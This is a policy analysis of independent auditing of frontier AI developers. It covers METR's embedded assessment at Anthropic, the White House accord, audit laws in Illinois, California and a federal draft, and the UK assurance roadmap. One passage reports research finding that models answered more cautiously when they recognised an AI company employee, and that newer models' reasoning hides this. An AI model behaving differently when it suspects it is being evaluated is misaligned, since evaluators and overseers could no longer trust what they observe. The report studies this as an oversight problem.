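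METR's two evaluations of Mythos models in 2026 show how much the terms can vary even between the same two organisations. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information. It reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but readers of the summary can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

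### From invitation to publication: METR inside Anthropic

METR had much more access and clearer rights in its next assessment. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify the slowdown. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. It also mentions a White House accord calling for external auditors. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

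The team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could build dangerous models sooner than anyone has planned for. METR read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with much other internal data.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised Anthropic would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

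The results came out on November 5. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

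METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of the risk report put the research speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

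So METR, which Anthropic could have dismissed, told the public something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. That is better evidence of independence than any statement of principle. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic resembles a seller anchor here. It gave METR access that no evaluator had described before, and got support for its claim that a slowdown could be verified. The terms of that access included a redaction right. Other developers may now ask for the same right, and the next evaluator will find it hard to refuse what METR accepted.

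### The case against embedded evaluators

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving evaluators desks beside the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects redactions to follow political and commercial interests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said auditors start going to staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Returning inspectors were lenient in the factory audits, which supports this worry.

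METR had close ties to the AI industry before it placed six people at Anthropic. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. Based on the paper's estimate of METR's size, the six people at Anthropic could be anywhere from an eighth to more than a quarter of its staff.

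These objections are strong, but keeping evaluators outside also has drawbacks. Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. METR probably could not have compared the public and private risk reports from outside. Rotating the team every year or so, and having a second organisation repeat part of its work, would keep most of the benefit of inside access and reduce the danger. Anthropic has already named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators.

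Access to a company doesn't guarantee an accurate view of how its models behave. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models gave more cautious answers when they identified the user as an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an evaluator working inside the company would find the change harder to notice.

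### No audit at a stated level so far

As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have published a completed audit of a developer at one of the four levels. The nearest case is from 2025, before the levels existed, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, later counted this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

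The October assessment is difficult to assign to one of AVERI's levels. METR's access went well beyond AAL-1, but it studied only one question and published its findings three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. AAL-2 requires months of work and a broader look at the company's practices. Depth and breadth increase together in AVERI's levels, whereas METR examined one part of the company in great depth. If AVERI wants evaluators to use its levels, it may need to let them state depth and breadth separately.

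### Who would demand an audit?

Brundage expects demand to come from insurers, investors and business customers. An insurer that covers a bank against interruptions might require audits of the AI models the bank depends on. Investors putting billions of dollars into a developer would want to know about hidden dangers. Large companies might refuse to buy a model without some assurance that it works as promised. Kahn adds that a publicly traded developer could face lawsuits if its share price fell after a failure that an audit might have caught.

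The argument is plausible for each group, but none of them seems to require such an audit yet. AIUC, the insurer's agent with the most obvious interest, evidently doesn't, since it has certified and insured AI agents while no developer had an audit at a stated level. It has proposed an underwriting standard that would consider audits of the underlying model. Other insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, so they no longer need to know how large the excluded risk is. Brundage and colleagues concede that insurance suits everyday losses from using AI better than it suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

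Investors have put enormous sums into frontier developers without seeing an audit. An investor deciding whether to buy shares wants the truth, but one who already owns them may not want a bad report published.

Business customers already receive SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from some frontier developers. These documents provide little information about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and most customers would not be the ones harmed if it did. A bank that insisted on a developer audited for this risk might currently find none to buy from.

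The main obstacles for a developer are the secrets it has to share and the chance of a bad result, rather than the price. A $1 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and one large contract that depended on it would pay for it many times over. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the market will be enough to get developers audited, partly because some, such as Safe Superintelligence, have little interest in selling to businesses. They recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, which would make those governments buyer anchors, as Seattle was for LEED.

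## Who might require AI audits: the White House accord, state laws and the UK roadmap

In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois had already passed a law that will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Promises and laws like these could create the demand for audits that insurers, investors and business customers have not yet created. But somebody still has to decide who is qualified to audit and who chooses the auditor.

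### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

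- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

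The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense. The card networks could enforce PCI DSS through their contracts with banks, but the White House has no similar way to enforce the accord against a company that breaks it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei describing the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety.

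The accord helps with the problem of going first because, like the contingent contracts Evans describes, it lets each company commit knowing that its rivals have done the same. The signatories include five of the seven developers whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compared, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

That does not make the companies anchor adopters of any particular scheme, because each can pick its own auditor and criteria. The result could be six reports that nobody can compare. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, both obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so purchasing departments at least saw the same kind of certificate from each.

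The White House has since added a deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in the Jerusalem Post, reported that officials had met the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This order is awkward because an auditor may have to agree a fee and a scope before anyone has settled what the controls should be.

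The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's safety controls work, and in early December no signatory appeared to have named an auditor to do this. Anthropic could argue that it already had one, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" and METR's team started work there about two weeks after the signing. But METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether its safety controls worked.

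### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord does not define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer might, for example, hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and an outside check on the assessors' work.

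Desai runs Schellman, which was the first assessor for AIUC-1 and, as the article discloses, sells AI assurance. Strict entry requirements would give an established audit firm an advantage over newcomers, and a rule that favoured accredited firms might shut out a non-profit such as METR, which knows far more about frontier models than most accountants do. Desai partly addresses this by saying that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

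The objection is still right, because nothing in the accord would stop a developer from choosing the least demanding evaluator it could find. Desai's example of progress, the joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, is less convincing. Schellman is well placed to sell that offering, and it covers AI agents, whereas the accord is about frontier models and the companies that train them.

### Illinois requires an audit

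Illinois has gone furthest of the American states in requiring AI audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main safety section.

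The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who understand frontier model safety, but no state body licenses auditors or checks their competence in advance. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

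The ban on financial interests does not explicitly cover consulting, so a firm that had designed a developer's controls could perhaps also audit them if it owned no shares in the developer. It would have to list its conflicts of interest in the report.

A bigger limitation is that each developer writes its own safety framework, which describes, for example, how it decides that a model has become dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following that framework, so a developer with a vague framework would pass more easily than one that made specific promises. SOC 2 has the same weakness, since companies write their own controls. The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which should expose some of the vaguer frameworks.

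The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a fairly thorough audit to cost. As with PCI DSS, the fine alone may not change a company's decision. Public embarrassment and the higher fines for repeat violations probably matter more.

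The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have believed in it, but it would also make competitors pay for audits that a careful company might have wanted anyway. The revenue threshold leaves a gap because developers that sell little would avoid both the audit and pressure from customers.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

California's governor signed two relevant acts on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire one. A developer that wants an audit may choose the organisation and pay it reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

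The companion act, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California must register with the state. The rule applies to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely commercial certificate might fall outside it. The conflict-of-interest rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.

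Legislators weakened one rule before enacting the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or negotiating a job with the client only while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore ask the developer for a job as soon as the audit ends, and one who hopes to do so has a reason to be lenient.

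The act also lets licensed accountants and accounting firms meet its independence rules by following their profession's own standards, including the AICPA's. If the state agency finds that an accountant broke the act, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. These provisions avoid duplicate rules for a profession that already has many. But the accusations against Delve concern reports that licensed firms signed under the same professional standards.

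Neither act makes the state a buyer anchor. California could have given sellers a reason to seek audits by requiring its agencies to buy only audited AI, much as Seattle required LEED certificates for its own buildings. The state will also publish a notice that registering an auditor does not mean endorsing it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the acts were a first step towards later requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

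Companies that signed the accord are due to hire auditors a year before California's deadline for its criteria. The Illinois duty begins in the same month as that deadline, a year before California's registration rule. The first auditors will therefore set many precedents, and regulators may find it hard to reject methods that large developers have already used.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* directed a legislative commission to consider whether the state should have a framework for independent verifiers and, if so, whether it could license them. The report was due by November 1, 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. In New York, the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill from July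 2026, would provide for third-party verification of AI developers' compliance with the state's transparency and safety rules.

### The federal draft would license auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers with revenue above $500 million to retain a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that. The director of a federal AI standards centre would license the verifiers.

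| | Illinois | California | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody in advance | A state agency designates some and registers others | A federal director licenses all of them |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from the licensed ones |
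| Main conflicts barred | Financial interests; pay that depends on the result | The same, plus auditing one's own work and using the client's recent staff | Anything that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Status | Law since July 2026 | Law since September 2026 | Discussion draft, released June 2026 |

The federal auditor would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor, because it would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether the developer follows its own framework. The draft defines safeguards as adequate if they reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This addresses the problem of vague frameworks, but nobody knows how to measure the risk or the benefits very precisely. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, which would give a developer a good reason to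 look for the auditor most likely to approve it.

The draft has a strong deterrent to leniency, at least in principle. The director would have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding that models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards. In Strausz's model, a certifier stays honest when it has enough future profit to lose, and a verifier that lost its licence would lose all its income from these audits. Illinois auditors do not face this penalty because they have no licence to lose. But the director would first have to discover the failure, and catastrophes may be too rare to reveal which auditors are careless. Regular re-checks by the director's staff would work better than waiting for a catastrophe.

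The requirement that verifiers be independent of the AI industry is harder to meet than it looks, because a verifier whose only clients were seven developers would get all its income from that industry, even with no other ties to it. The draft leaves the details to the director, who could limit the income from any one client or require some other source of funding.

The draft was still "under deliberation" after its release on June 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026). It includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models, so it might replace the Illinois audit rather than add to it. Its transparency rules, which verifiers would help enforce, expire after three years unless Congress renews them. The first audits are due only after a year, so a new audit firm might hesitate to hire staff for a market that could shrink soon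 afterward.

Illinois, California and the federal draft all let the developer choose its auditor. The Gujarat experiment took that choice away from the plants, which could not opt out because the law required them to be audited. Illinois now requires audits too, so it could also have taken the choice away from developers. A law can create demand for audits in place of an anchor adopter, but it has to do more than require them to make auditors less dependent on their clients.

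### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

SB 813 originally gave developers a reason to seek an audit but did not require one. The bill came from Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described Fathom's idea as giving companies some legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the early versions said that if a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, a court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care. The person suing could still win, but would have to overcome that presumption.

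An example with invented numbers shows why this would create demand. Suppose a developer faces a 4% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected annual loss of $20 million. If the presumption halves that chance, a certificate is worth $10 million a year, and the developer would pay $1 million for the audit even if no customer had heard of the certificate. A shield could therefore start a market without an anchor adopter.

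The developer would gain the same protection from any approved certifier, so it would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose the protection is worth $10 million and every certifier charges $1 million. The developer's expected gain is $5 million with a strict certifier that passes 60% of applicants, and $8.5 million with a lenient one that passes 95%. In Lerner and Tirole's model, buyers limit this kind of shopping because they discount a lenient certifier's approval. A legal presumption removes that discount, since a court would have to start from the same presumption whichever approved certifier signed the certificate.

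Supporters of a shield can reply that the state would control who issues the certificates. In the early versions of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved certifiers for three years at a time and written rules on their conflicts of interest, so a lenient certifier could have lost its approval. That safeguard depends on the state noticing the leniency, and a certifier can be lenient for years before a serious accident exposes it.

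Legislators dropped the presumption. The final version treats a company's audit to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can consider how good the audit was. Suppose careful audits impress the jury, so that passing one is worth $4 million to the developer, while passing a lenient one is worth only $1 million. The strict certifier now offers the developer an expected gain of $1.4 million, and the lenient one an expected loss of $50,000.

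So the weaker protection rewards the better auditor, if juries can tell better auditors from worse ones. It also gives developers much less reason to have an audit, because the most they can gain falls from $8.5 million to $1.4 million. A developer may also worry that a critical report would help the other side in court. The Illinois audit section doesn't need such a reward for passing, and has none, because the audit is compulsory.

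### Are auditors ready for a legal role?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle but warns against rushing it into law. Its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

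Part of this criticism applies to the Illinois law. It covers catastrophes, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The audit would not check whether a model treats job applicants unfairly or leaks a hospital's records. Lawmakers had a reason to start with the worst dangers, since buyers have little incentive to pay for protection against them. But people who hear that a developer "passed its safety audit" may assume the audit covered more common harms too.

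A second objection concerns the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran its tests properly without knowing whether the results are meaningful.

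Businesses made a similar point about California's registry. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards, and said that a registry without them would lead to poor audits and "breed distrust". Industry associations including TechCA also opposed the bill, while Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The Chamber's members might have to pay for the audits, but its argument has some merit, since under the enacted text auditors are to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

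The Transparency Coalition, which testified for the California bills, replies with the example of financial auditing. Accounting firms risk their reputations on every audit they sign, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the example also weakens the coalition's argument, because the threat of ruin had not stopped Andersen from approving them. A better answer to the Chamber is that standards rarely appear before anyone needs them. The council behind LEED learned what was wrong with its first criteria by certifying a dozen buildings, and AI auditors will probably need to learn from some real clients too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois has given auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

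### The British plan for a profession

The British government tried to improve the supply of auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of less than £2 million each. It suggested that this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent assurance firms made up a small part of the market.

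The government considered three ways to show buyers which auditors to trust:

- Professional certification checks the person. An auditor might pass an exam and promise to follow a code of ethics, as accountants do.
- Process certification checks the method, such as a particular way of testing a recruitment tool for bias.
- Accreditation checks the firm, including its staff, its procedures and its independence.

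The UK roadmap started with individual auditors, planning a voluntary code of ethics as an early step towards professional certification. The other two routes depend more on agreed standards for auditing AI, which were still immature. This order was sensible for a young field because a good auditor can adapt when the technology changes, while a certified test may be out of date within months. But accreditation was possible for some audits, and BSI obtained it four months later for those under ISO/IEC 42001.

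A profession can also help an auditor refuse to sign a misleading report. The auditor can point to a code that every competitor has to follow, and a client that wants a more lenient report will have fewer auditors to turn to. But SOC 2 auditors belong to a licensed profession, and the AICPA has still had to warn them about pressure from software vendors. A professional body also depends on its members' subscriptions and may be slow to expel them.

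Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and its successor can change or drop the plan. The more basic problem is that the qualification is voluntary. As with a new certificate, auditors have little reason to earn it until clients ask for it, and clients are unlikely to ask until enough auditors have it. A government department could help solve this by hiring only auditors who hold the qualification to audit its own AI systems.
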